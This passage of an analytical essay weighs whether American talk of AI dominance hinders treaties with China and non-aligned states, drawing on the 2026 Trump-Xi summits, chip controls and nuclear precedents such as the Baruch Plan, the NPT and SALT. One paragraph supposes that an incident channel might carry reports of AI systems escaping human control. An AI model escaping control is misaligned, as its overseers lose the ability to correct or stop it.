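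Kyle Chan of Brookings told AsiaOne that the United States and China behave differently because the United States already has a network of allies, while China has to win over other countries to build a coalition. This gives what he called "swing countries" some power. Vladimir Norov warns in *Between Washington and Beijing* (2026), an opinion article in On Line Opinion, that demanding loyalty from Central Asia could lead Washington to give China the advantage.

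### Would they accept chip denial as enforcement?

All this could mean that non-aligned states distrust American aims and would treat a refusal to sell chips as an excuse. It could also mean that they pay little attention to what American officials say about dominance and get good technology wherever the price is decent.

Their behaviour fits the second reading better. Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia all want American technology, even though Washington has said for two years that it means to dominate the field. In November Qatar went further and accepted American monitoring of its data centres in return for up to 300,000 chips. It only had to want the chips more than it minded the monitoring, whether or not it believed that the United States cared about safety.

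These purchases reveal little about how the governments see American motives, because they had almost no alternative. Only Nvidia and a few other American firms can supply advanced chips in such numbers, so a government may distrust the seller completely and still buy. Purchases would be much more revealing if Huawei had comparable chips to export. Distrust would then be the obvious explanation if a Gulf state paid extra for Chinese chips, whereas staying with Nvidia at the same price would show that the talk of dominance hadn't mattered much. Humain's choice of a Chinese model doesn't settle the question, because an open model is both cheaper and safer from American interference, and Humain could have chosen it for either reason.

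These purchases also don't show how a government would react if it were refused chips. States that tolerate talk of dominance while they can buy chips might hold it against the United States if the supply stopped. The polls on interference suggest that the public in many countries would be receptive to politicians who blamed American ambition.

If the second reading is right, though, a treaty needs less trust than the Chinese case would suggest. A non-aligned government could think the safety argument was a pretext and still join, because only members get chips. It would ask what it was being offered, whether it had a say in the rules, and whether those rules stopped it from building its own AI. The draft by Scher and colleagues handles access to chips decently but the other two concerns poorly.

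Washington's policy of asking countries to choose between the US and China makes the offer harder to believe. Under Pax Silica, countries must already join an American-led group or lose their standing as trusted partners, and a treaty with chip denial would sound rather similar to an official in Jakarta. But there would be no safety reason to object if Indonesia also belonged to a Chinese organisation, and the treaty's backers should want China itself to join. If American officials still required countries to choose after signing such a treaty, Indonesia would have good grounds to call the chip denial containment.

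Countries that join for the chips can also weaken the treaty. Governments in Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf have to check that servers are at their declared locations and pursue the companies that move them. A government that privately regards the rules as an American trick can sign them, take its chips and enforce them badly.

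## Can Washington and Beijing agree on AI while both seek to lead?

Kazakhstan and Qatar made AI deals with Washington without first deciding whether its motives were good. The best argument against the idea that talk of dominance would spoil a treaty is that rivals may be able to do the same. On this view, governments sign agreements when each expects to gain and can check that the other is complying. Washington and Moscow signed arms treaties during the Cold War while each was trying to get ahead of the other.

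A Chinese official who is convinced that Washington wants to dominate the world through AI might even want a treaty more than a colleague who isn't. Countries that fully trust each other have little need for inspectors, but if inspectors can confirm that American companies have stopped their largest training runs, China is safer whatever the Americans intend.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026, while both governments were openly trying to lead in AI. By American accounts, each meeting produced some agreement on AI.

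### The three meetings

Relations were strained when Trump visited Beijing in May. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists recent quarrels, including American sanctions on Chinese companies over Iran and a White House memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments still agreed to launch new talks on AI safety. Former officials told him the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hoped to learn the same about America, so both governments could want the talks without trusting each other.

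Expert opinion on the visit was mixed. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, reported few major new deals and no change in strategic competition. Analysts at Fudan University called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising and thought the meeting had made the discussion more pragmatic.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Just beforehand, *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. The visit produced even narrower cooperation, with the two governments setting up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreeing to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as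 soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

At the same summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Here the wish to lead did limit what the two countries could agree on, but because the US was unwilling to accept rules, not because of Chinese distrust.

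In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Within a week, the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

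After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Trump's remark in September about preserving American leadership did not prevent a friendly summit in Shenzhen, and neither did the new chip controls, which hurt Chinese companies much more than a slogan does. This is decent evidence for the argument from interests. But Xi had good reasons unrelated to AI to be friendly, since he was hosting a summit of Pacific economies that week and the two countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

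### Two versions of what they agreed

The White House published its list of results from the September summit as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's list appeared the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI side by side, and they are nearly identical. The accounts of the November meeting have much less in common.

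| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status in September | Established | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Human control, in Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions; no autonomy for major military actions | AI should always remain under human control |

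The White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", CBS News reported, but China's list uses only "AI". The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but a limit would need a shared definition. Trump said that he and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen but not its definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

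The difference over military decisions is more serious. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account mentions neither weapons nor the "minimum guardrails" in BigGo Finance's headline. Xi may well have agreed to everything Bessent described and preferred not to publish it, but a government can easily deny a promise that only the other side has announced.

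Bessent's wording is also loose. He said humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, and then that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major" military actions. Some warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a person choosing each target, which would break the first rule but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

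### The nuclear statement of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi had made a clearer agreement of this kind in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting. The agreement covered one decision, which only a handful of people in each country can make, so there was little room to argue about its meaning.

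The agreement also required little change from either country. The United States had already adopted the policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and there was no sign that China wanted a machine to decide when to launch its missiles. Neither country promised to build fewer weapons or weaker AI.

At the Lima meeting, Xi complained to Biden about the "small yard, high fence" policy. About two weeks later, Biden's Commerce Department restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and added more chipmaking machines to its controls. In 2026, an agreement on how to use AI again coincided with new restrictions on the hardware. Beijing made much the same sort of deal with Biden, who had an AI safety policy, as with Trump, who talks of dominance. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that American rhetoric makes little difference to agreements this modest.

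Talks can also lapse easily. Biden's officials held only one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. On 10 November 2026, Bessent was still describing the new dialogue as something the two countries were establishing (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*).

### What was left out

The results so far are mostly about communication, with two promises about how to use AI:

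| Meeting | Result | What it asks of each country |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | Restraint in use |
| Beijing, May 2026 | New talks on AI safety | Communication |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Communication |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Restraint in use |

As of early December 2026, neither government has announced a limit on how powerful a model its companies may train, and the two have not announced a joint policy of refusing chips to anyone else. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

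The planned exchange on testing comes closest to an agreement on limits. If American and Chinese scientists agreed on how to tell whether a model is dangerous, their governments would have a basis for setting limits. But either government could learn to run the tests without promising to act on the results.

Asked whether competition would undermine the military understanding, Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He meant this as reassurance, and he was probably right, because an agreement that doesn't limit competition can last while the two countries compete. For the same reason, the understanding is little evidence of whether they could agree to stop competing.

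The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a general version of this point in 1996. Other scholars had drawn hopeful conclusions from the fact that states comply with most of their treaties, even without much enforcement. Downs and his colleagues replied that most treaties require little that states wouldn't have done anyway. A treaty that requires a large change gives its members a larger incentive to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement. High compliance with easy agreements is therefore a poor guide to how states would behave under demanding ones.

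### The price of cheating

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the incentive to cheat matters. Suppose a training limit is worth 3 points to each country if both obey it. A country that cheats undetected gets ahead and gains 5. If inspectors catch it, the other country resumes its own work and the cheater gains nothing.

If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat, cheating is worth 2.5 points on average and obeying is worth 3, so both countries obey. But suppose a secret lead in AI would be decisive, and worth 30. Cheating is then worth 15 on average, and the same inspectors are nowhere near good enough. Both countries obey only if:

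chance of detection > 1 − (value of obeying ÷ value of undetected cheating)

| Agreement | Value of obeying | Value of undetected cheating | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | 3 | 2 | None |
| Training limit, small advantage from cheating | 3 | 5 | Over 40% |
| Training limit, decisive advantage from cheating | 3 | 30 | Over 90% |
| The same, but both governments fear a catastrophe | 15 | 30 | Over 50% |

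The two governments could agree on an incident channel with no means of enforcing it because a country that ignores the channel gains very little, as the first row shows. The promise about military decisions could also work without enforcement, at least for now. Nobody could verify it, since an inspector can't see whether a person approved a strike and engineers can change the software after an inspection. Both governments can accept this as long as they would want a human involved anyway. If AI came to fight much faster than people could follow, keeping the promise would put a country at a military disadvantage, and compliance would need checking.

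American rhetoric matters to the third row because Beijing has to estimate how much Washington would gain by cheating. An American president who says he wants "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance is telling Beijing that he puts a very high value on being ahead. A Chinese negotiator who believes him would demand much better inspections. The argument from interests is right that a treaty can work without trust, but each side has to guess the other's interests, partly from what officials say.

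The communication agreements could help with the fourth row. If the incident channel carried credible reports of AI systems escaping control in both countries, each government would value a limit more and could accept weaker inspections. This seems the most likely way for the small agreements to lead to a large one, but it depends on governments reporting incidents that embarrass their own companies. Neither government's published text defines an incident, so either could easily avoid reporting one.

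Small agreements might also build trust directly. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides could start with farm trade, a relatively easy area, which would help build mutual trust. He expected progress on AI and chip controls to be harder.

### China also wants to lead

China announced its ambition to lead in AI before the United States did. Under the State Council's AI plan of July 2017, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also covered military uses and called for civilian and military researchers to share their results. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China had to be at the forefront of AI research and its core technologies.

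The party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, adopted in October 2025, are in the same spirit. They call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and other technologies where China depends on foreigners, and for China to seize the commanding heights in applying AI to industry.

American talk of AI dominance is less remarkable given that Chinese officials have written plans to lead in AI for years. An official who helped write China's 2017 AI plan is unlikely to be shocked that Washington has a plan too.

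The American plan, however, includes denying computing power to adversaries, whereas China's plans mostly describe what China will build for itself. China also withholds goods when it suits Beijing, as it did with rare earths in 2025, but it has no comparable leverage over another country's AI development.

Even if the words are unremarkable, a limit is harder to reach when both governments have this aim. Both would be in the third row of the calculation. Each would expect the other to cheat and could quote the other's official plans to explain why. American officials who oppose a slowdown already do this, as when Bessent argued that America can't pause because China won't.

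China's emphasis on applications may make agreement easier. MIRI's draft treaty lets members keep their existing models, so a country that mainly wanted AI in its factories and hospitals would lose less under it than one that mainly wanted to build superintelligence first. It's uncertain how well this describes China, since its leaders may have private ambitions that its planning documents don't reflect, and DeepSeek was founded to pursue AGI.

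### Why is there no wider agreement?

Rhetoric is one of at least four possible reasons, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compute gap | China refuses limits that would preserve the American lead, and becomes more willing as its chips improve | China's refusal to join nuclear arms talks is a parallel |
| Verification | Both want a limit, but talks stall over inspections | None, because the agreements so far didn't need inspectors |
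| Domestic opposition to regulation | Washington refuses limits on its companies even when China isn't involved | Strong |
| Rhetoric | China refuses from Washington what it would accept from a neutral country | Weak |

On the same day in Shenzhen, Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and made no arms-control commitments. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the ground that its arsenal is far smaller than the other two countries'. Beijing could resist AI talks by making the same argument about its data centres.

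The parallel is imperfect because the terms of an AI limit could favour the country that is behind. A freeze on the number of chips would make China's shortage permanent. A cap on the size of training runs, set at a level Chinese companies have already passed, would remove much of the benefit Americans get from having more chips. If China rejected the freeze but accepted the cap, the compute gap would be the obvious explanation. If it rejected both, there would be some other obstacle to agreement.

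The two countries could test verification fairly easily without agreeing to any limit. Each could invite the other's inspectors into one large data centre for a trial. If both wanted a treaty but the trial failed because nobody could protect military or commercial secrets, the difficulty would be practical, and polite language from Washington wouldn't solve it.

Domestic opposition to AI limits best explains the present situation. Trump said publicly in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, and his administration also fights AI laws passed by American states, which have nothing to do with Beijing. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China's government faces less opposition at home. It already requires companies to submit public chatbots to a security assessment before release, so it could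 impose limits if its leaders wanted to.

Domestic opposition is itself tied to dominance, since Trump avoided guardrails to keep the American lead. On this account, the wish for dominance stops Washington from making an offer, so nobody knows whether the talk about dominance would stop Beijing from accepting one. If Congress passed binding limits on American companies and talks with China still failed, domestic opposition would no longer be enough to explain the failure.

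Isolating the effect of rhetoric would require a comparison in which little else changed. A country such as Singapore could propose a limit to Beijing in the same words Washington had already used. The obligations, inspections and compute gap would be the same, so a warmer Chinese response would suggest that who proposed the limit had mattered. Alternatively, American officials could stop talking about dominance for a year while leaving chip controls unchanged. If Chinese negotiators then became more flexible, that would indicate that the rhetoric itself had hindered agreement.

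Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A proposal there for even a small limit on AI, with inspections in both countries, would provide better evidence of whether the two countries can agree than all the events of 2026 so far, because Beijing would have to explain what it objected to.

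## Have governments that sought supremacy later been believed on arms limits?

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and tried to keep a lead long afterwards. It also proposed arms limits during that time, and other governments had to decide whether it was sincere. Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and signed the SALT agreements of 1972.

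Three cases can't prove much, and nuclear weapons differ from AI in important ways. But these cases are the closest thing we have to a test of whether a government that has sought supremacy can later be believed on arms limits.

### The Baruch Plan

After the Second World War, some American officials called the atomic bomb "the winning weapon" and expected it to give them power over Moscow in negotiations. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early nuclear diplomacy and its lessons for AI, adds that Washington was secretly trying to monopolise the world's high-grade uranium. That was the nearest equivalent in 1946 to controlling the supply of AI chips.

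Some in the same government wanted to give up the monopoly. In March 1946 a State Department committee, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that a United Nations authority own all uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that none of those countries would be helpless if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of the process, and the committee set no date for it to stop making them.

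President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives liked him. Baruch made it tougher. In his speech to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he set out roughly this order of steps:

1. Governments agree on a treaty that creates the authority. The United States explains enough of its knowledge for them to understand the proposal, and reveals more after ratification.
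2. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's, and takes control of them.
3. The authority takes over dangerous plants and inspects the rest. No country can veto the punishment of a violator.
4. Once all this is working, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and gives the authority the rest of its know-how.

Baruch said that before a country gave up a winning weapon "it must have more than words to reassure it". He meant the United States, but Soviet diplomats could have said the same about its promise to disarm at some later stage.

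Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan required Moscow to give up both before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have abandoned the process halfway and lost little. By then it would also have known where to attack the Soviet programme if it wanted to.

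Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would ban atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish its own violators, and the Security Council veto would remain. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have to disarm first and trust the Soviet Union afterwards, just as the American proposal had required the Soviet Union to make the first sacrifice.

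The Soviet newspaper Pravda asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international authority would probably be American in practice. Chinese officials could raise nearly the same two objections to a chip treaty.

In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan. They included Brazil, Egypt and Mexico, so at least some governments outside the American alliance believed in it. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which ended the plan because it couldn't work without Soviet cooperation.

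Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would almost certainly have failed even if the United States had not wanted to stay ahead. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and didn't want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin wouldn't have given up his own bomb. By the middle of 1946, the Truman administration had also lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and continued the talks mainly for propaganda.

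American confidence made matters worse, because a government that expects a long lead has little reason to offer much for an agreement. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought Soviet industry was far too backward to copy the bomb soon, and many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Baruch also told Americans so often that abolishing the veto was essential that he left himself little room to compromise on it. Critics such as Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would decide for themselves whether to fight. A president who has promised voters unchallenged dominance in AI could have the same difficulty accepting equal limits, even if Beijing ignored the promise.

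### A treaty written by two rivals

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear weapons, and neither wanted West Germany or a dozen other countries to have any. In August 1967 their delegations in Geneva submitted identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty. The UN General Assembly endorsed the finished text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and governments began signing it on 1 July.

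The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The countries without weapons therefore immediately gave up the option to acquire them, while the United States gave up very little beyond the freedom to share its bombs.

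About 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty anyway. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined, and in 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency as one of the best precedents for AI, because they combine binding promises with independent checks.

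Most of those states didn't need to believe that Washington was unselfish. Many had no wish to build a bomb and were glad of a promise that their neighbours wouldn't build one either. US allies already had American protection. The Soviet Union also sponsored the treaty, so it couldn't be explained as an American scheme to contain the Soviets.

Some American allies were suspicious for commercial reasons. West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would learn their industrial secrets and burden their companies, while American competitors faced no inspections. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same inspectors. The offer did much to answer the complaint, though it did almost nothing to prevent proliferation, since the United States already had the bomb. The United States gave up little because the offer excluded anything with direct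 military significance.

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly sponsored the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that didn't satisfy everyone. China denounced it as a conspiracy between the superpowers to protect their monopoly, even though China was one of the five countries allowed to keep their nuclear weapons, and it didn't join until 1992. If China wrote a chip treaty with the United States now, its diplomats could expect to hear the same charge from India or Brazil.

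At the Geneva talks, India wanted the nuclear powers to stop adding to their arsenals at the same time as other states promised not to build nuclear weapons. The treaty didn't require this, so India refused to sign and called it discriminatory, which it plainly is. India also had a less principled reason. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later, so Indian leaders wanted to keep the option of building one.

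### The suppliers' group

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes without requiring inspections. The following year, seven countries that exported nuclear technology began meeting privately in London. They included France, which hadn't joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as well as the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1978 the enlarged group published guidelines that required buyers to accept inspections and asked sellers to be careful with technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. The group became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

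Developing countries called the nuclear suppliers' group a cartel. They had a point, because the suppliers had met in secret and given buyers no say, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. But an ordinary cartel restricts sales to make more money, while these suppliers were mostly turning down business.

A dispute over Brazil shows how little this helped. Washington wouldn't let American companies sell Brazil enrichment technology. In 1975 a West German company won a very large contract to build reactors there, partly because the West German government was willing to include it. When American officials tried to stop the deal, many Brazilians and West Germans suspected commercial jealousy. They thought the American policy served American companies, even though those companies had lost sales because of it. Brazil's armed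 forces later started a secret enrichment programme of their own.

In 1975, a refusal looked commercially motivated even though it cost American companies money. A refusal to supply chips would look far more so today, because the US government has taken a share of chip revenue and promotes the American AI stack.

The suppliers' early rules were also milder than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Until 1992 the suppliers generally let a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty buy a reactor if it accepted inspection of that reactor. Under the draft treaty, a country that had not joined would face a presumption of denial for AI chips even if it offered to open its data centres to inspection, although it could rent chips remotely.

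Selling chips to any data centre that accepts full inspection would make a safety motive much easier to believe, but it would also give governments less reason to join a treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decided that inspecting single reactors left too much room for secret work elsewhere, and from 1992 it required inspections at all of a buyer's nuclear sites. It didn't apply this stricter rule equally, because it exempted India in 2008.

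### From superiority to "sufficiency"

Richard Nixon's path to the SALT agreements is the closest parallel to a president who talks of dominance and later wants a treaty. During the 1968 campaign, he said the United States couldn't bargain with the Russians until it had restored its superiority, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The New Missile Gap* (1968). In a radio speech quoted by Time (1968), he warned of a "gravely serious security gap".

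The gap existed partly because Nixon left out submarine-launched missiles. The two countries were close in land-based missiles, with 1,054 American and 900 Soviet by Time's count. But American submarines could launch 656 missiles, while Soviet submarines could launch fewer than 80.

Nixon won the presidency by promising superiority. A week after he took office, a reporter asked him what superiority could mean when each country could already destroy the other. Nixon (1969), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that "sufficiency" was a better term than superiority or parity. He said talk of superiority might put the other side in an inferior position and so give "great impetus to its own arms race". Critics now make a very similar argument about AI dominance.

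In the same answer, he said that sufficiency would meet his guideline for superiority. A Soviet analyst could reasonably have concluded that he was still pursuing superiority under another name.

The internal record supports both readings. *National Security Decision Memorandum 16* (1969) gave government agencies four criteria for sufficiency, all of which a country can meet without being ahead. American forces had to be able to strike back after a surprise attack, give Moscow no reason to strike first in a crisis, prevent it from doing significantly more damage than it would suffer, and limit the harm from a small or accidental attack.

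But Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had written to him a month earlier that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes how the Pentagon pursued that edge. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would produce much better anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming warheads. In 1971 they wanted a treaty that gave the United States four bases for every Soviet one.

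Congress had already weakened their position. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over money for the first two bases, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that they wouldn't get many more, so they began to favour holding the Soviet Union to the same low number. The Americans proposed this in April 1970, and the Soviets immediately accepted it in principle. When the Pentagon later tried to get an advantage, the Soviets insisted on equal numbers, and Nixon and Kissinger decided that no other terms were negotiable.

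Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two missile-defense sites, later reduced to one. The other froze the number of offensive missiles for five years. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* explains that the Soviets had more missiles, but the Americans had a large and growing lead in warheads because only they could put several independently aimed warheads on a single missile. The Americans also had far better long-range bombers, which the freeze didn't cover.

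### Did the new word matter?

The order of events suggests that Nixon's choice of words mattered very little to Moscow. Johnson announced on 1 July 1968 that the two countries would soon start talks on nuclear arms, so the Soviets had agreed to talk before Nixon campaigned on superiority and well before he dropped the term. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August did more to delay the talks than anything Nixon said.

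Near-parity is a better explanation. On the day of Johnson's announcement, the American broadcaster Bill Downs thought near-parity had led the Soviet Union to accept both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the talks (Downs, 1968, *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*). State Department historians write in *Foreign Relations of the United States* that Nixon learned on taking office that the Soviet Union had reached "rough strategic parity". By the time of one of his later reports to Congress, the Soviet Union led in land-based missiles by 1,440 to 1,054, according to Time's *Nixon's World*.

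Nixon gave the same explanation in *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, a passage from that report, where he argued that seeking a large advantage would be pointless because both countries would spend whatever it took to keep the balance. The 1963 test ban fits the pattern too. War on the Rocks notes that the two countries concluded it only after the Soviets had caught up in atmospheric testing, and that earlier American attempts to gain an advantage through arms control had been too obvious to work.

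The new word was probably more useful at home than abroad. Nixon had promised superiority and was going to sign an agreement for something like equality, so he needed to describe it in a way that didn't sound like defeat. A later president who wanted an AI treaty would need a replacement for "dominance" for the same reason, even if Chinese leaders didn't believe it.

Moscow also didn't have to take Nixon's word, because each country could count the other's missile silos and large radars from satellites. Soviet leaders could sign even if they thought he still wanted superiority, as much of his Pentagon did, because they would see any new silos. Data centres are also visible from space, but satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

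The history of the next treaty, START, is less encouraging. Cameron (2025) argues in *Negotiating Primacy* that the United States used the idea of "strategic stability" in the talks of the 1980s to tip the nuclear balance in its favour. Strategic stability was supposed to mean that neither country would gain by striking first. The Reagan administration described large Soviet missiles as destabilising and its own accurate new weapons as stabilising, and the 1991 treaty largely followed this view. Other historians see the treaty as an advance for both countries, and it did cut both arsenals deeply.

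If Cameron is right, American officials once successfully used a concept of shared safety to pursue primacy. A Chinese negotiator who suspected that "AI safety" would serve the same purpose could cite this as a good precedent.

### Comparing the cases

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | SALT agreements, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rhetoric | Peace through international control, with talk of a "winning weapon" | Stopping the spread of weapons | Superiority in 1968, sufficiency from 1969 |
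| Balance with Moscow | American monopoly | Soviet Union catching up fast | Near-parity |
| What the United States would give up | All its bombs, at the last stage | Sharing its bombs with others | Most missile defence, and extra missiles for five years |
| Sponsors | The United States alone | Both rivals | Both rivals |
| Response | Ten votes for, but Moscow refused | Nearly every state joined, but India refused | Both signed |

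Rhetoric doesn't predict the outcome in these cases. Baruch spoke movingly about saving mankind in 1946 and won no agreement, while Nixon campaigned on superiority and signed limits less than four years later. The size of the sacrifice doesn't predict the outcome well either, since the United States offered to give up the most in 1946, and the timing seems to have mattered more.

Parity and joint sponsorship both fit the results with Moscow, but they occurred together each time, so three cases can't separate their effects. Parity may well have made joint sponsorship possible, because a country that is far behind has good reason to fear that any limit will keep it there.

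### What a later government could do

An American government that wanted others to believe in its safety motive could begin by reversing the sequence in Baruch's plan. It could stop American companies from training models above a certain size before asking China for anything, and let the limit lapse after a year if China didn't match it. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others also refrained. The three main nuclear powers signed the test ban less than two months later. A year's restraint would be a credible signal because American companies would lose part of their lead. An act of Congress would be more convincing than an executive order, because a president can quickly cancel an order.

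A government that gives up a weapon without inspection may not convince anybody that it has done so. In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, who became one of the programme's leaders and later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement. The Americans had in fact stopped, but the treaty had no inspectors to confirm it.

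Foreign inspectors in American data centres would therefore be more convincing than another speech. The United States has accepted foreign inspectors before. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, Soviet and later Russian inspectors spent 13 years monitoring a rocket plant in Magna, Utah. AI companies would worry about trade secrets, and the Pentagon about military ones, so the first visits could be limited to counting chips and checking records of large training runs. Johnson's 1967 offer suggests that even a partial inspection can remove a specific complaint.

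Chip sales would have to change as well. The government could give up its share of the revenue, publish the conditions a buyer must meet, and keep the officials who promote American AI abroad out of licensing decisions. It would need to stop asking whether a buyer also belongs to China's AI organisation. The dispute over Brazil suggests that foreigners might still suspect a commercial motive. Giving importing countries seats on the body that writes the rules would help, though the nuclear suppliers didn't do this.

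A later president could abandon an arms limit that a predecessor had accepted. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either country leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Maurer found that officials in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff insisted on this clause over Soviet objections, hoping for a better time to pursue missile defence. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, when Russia was far too weak to match an American programme.

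The treaty had still lasted thirty years. An AI agreement that lasted ten might give researchers enough time to learn how to control much more powerful systems, if the people who want a pause are right about what researchers could do with it. But Beijing would have to plan for the possibility that the agreement would last only until the next US election.

The State Department committee of 1946 offered a partial answer when it proposed spreading nuclear plants among many countries. A chip treaty could likewise place some of the members' shared data centres outside the United States, so that the other members would keep the machines if Washington withdrew. This protection would fade within a few years as the chips went out of date. Congress would also strongly oppose the arrangement, since the machines would be just as useful to a member that broke the rules.

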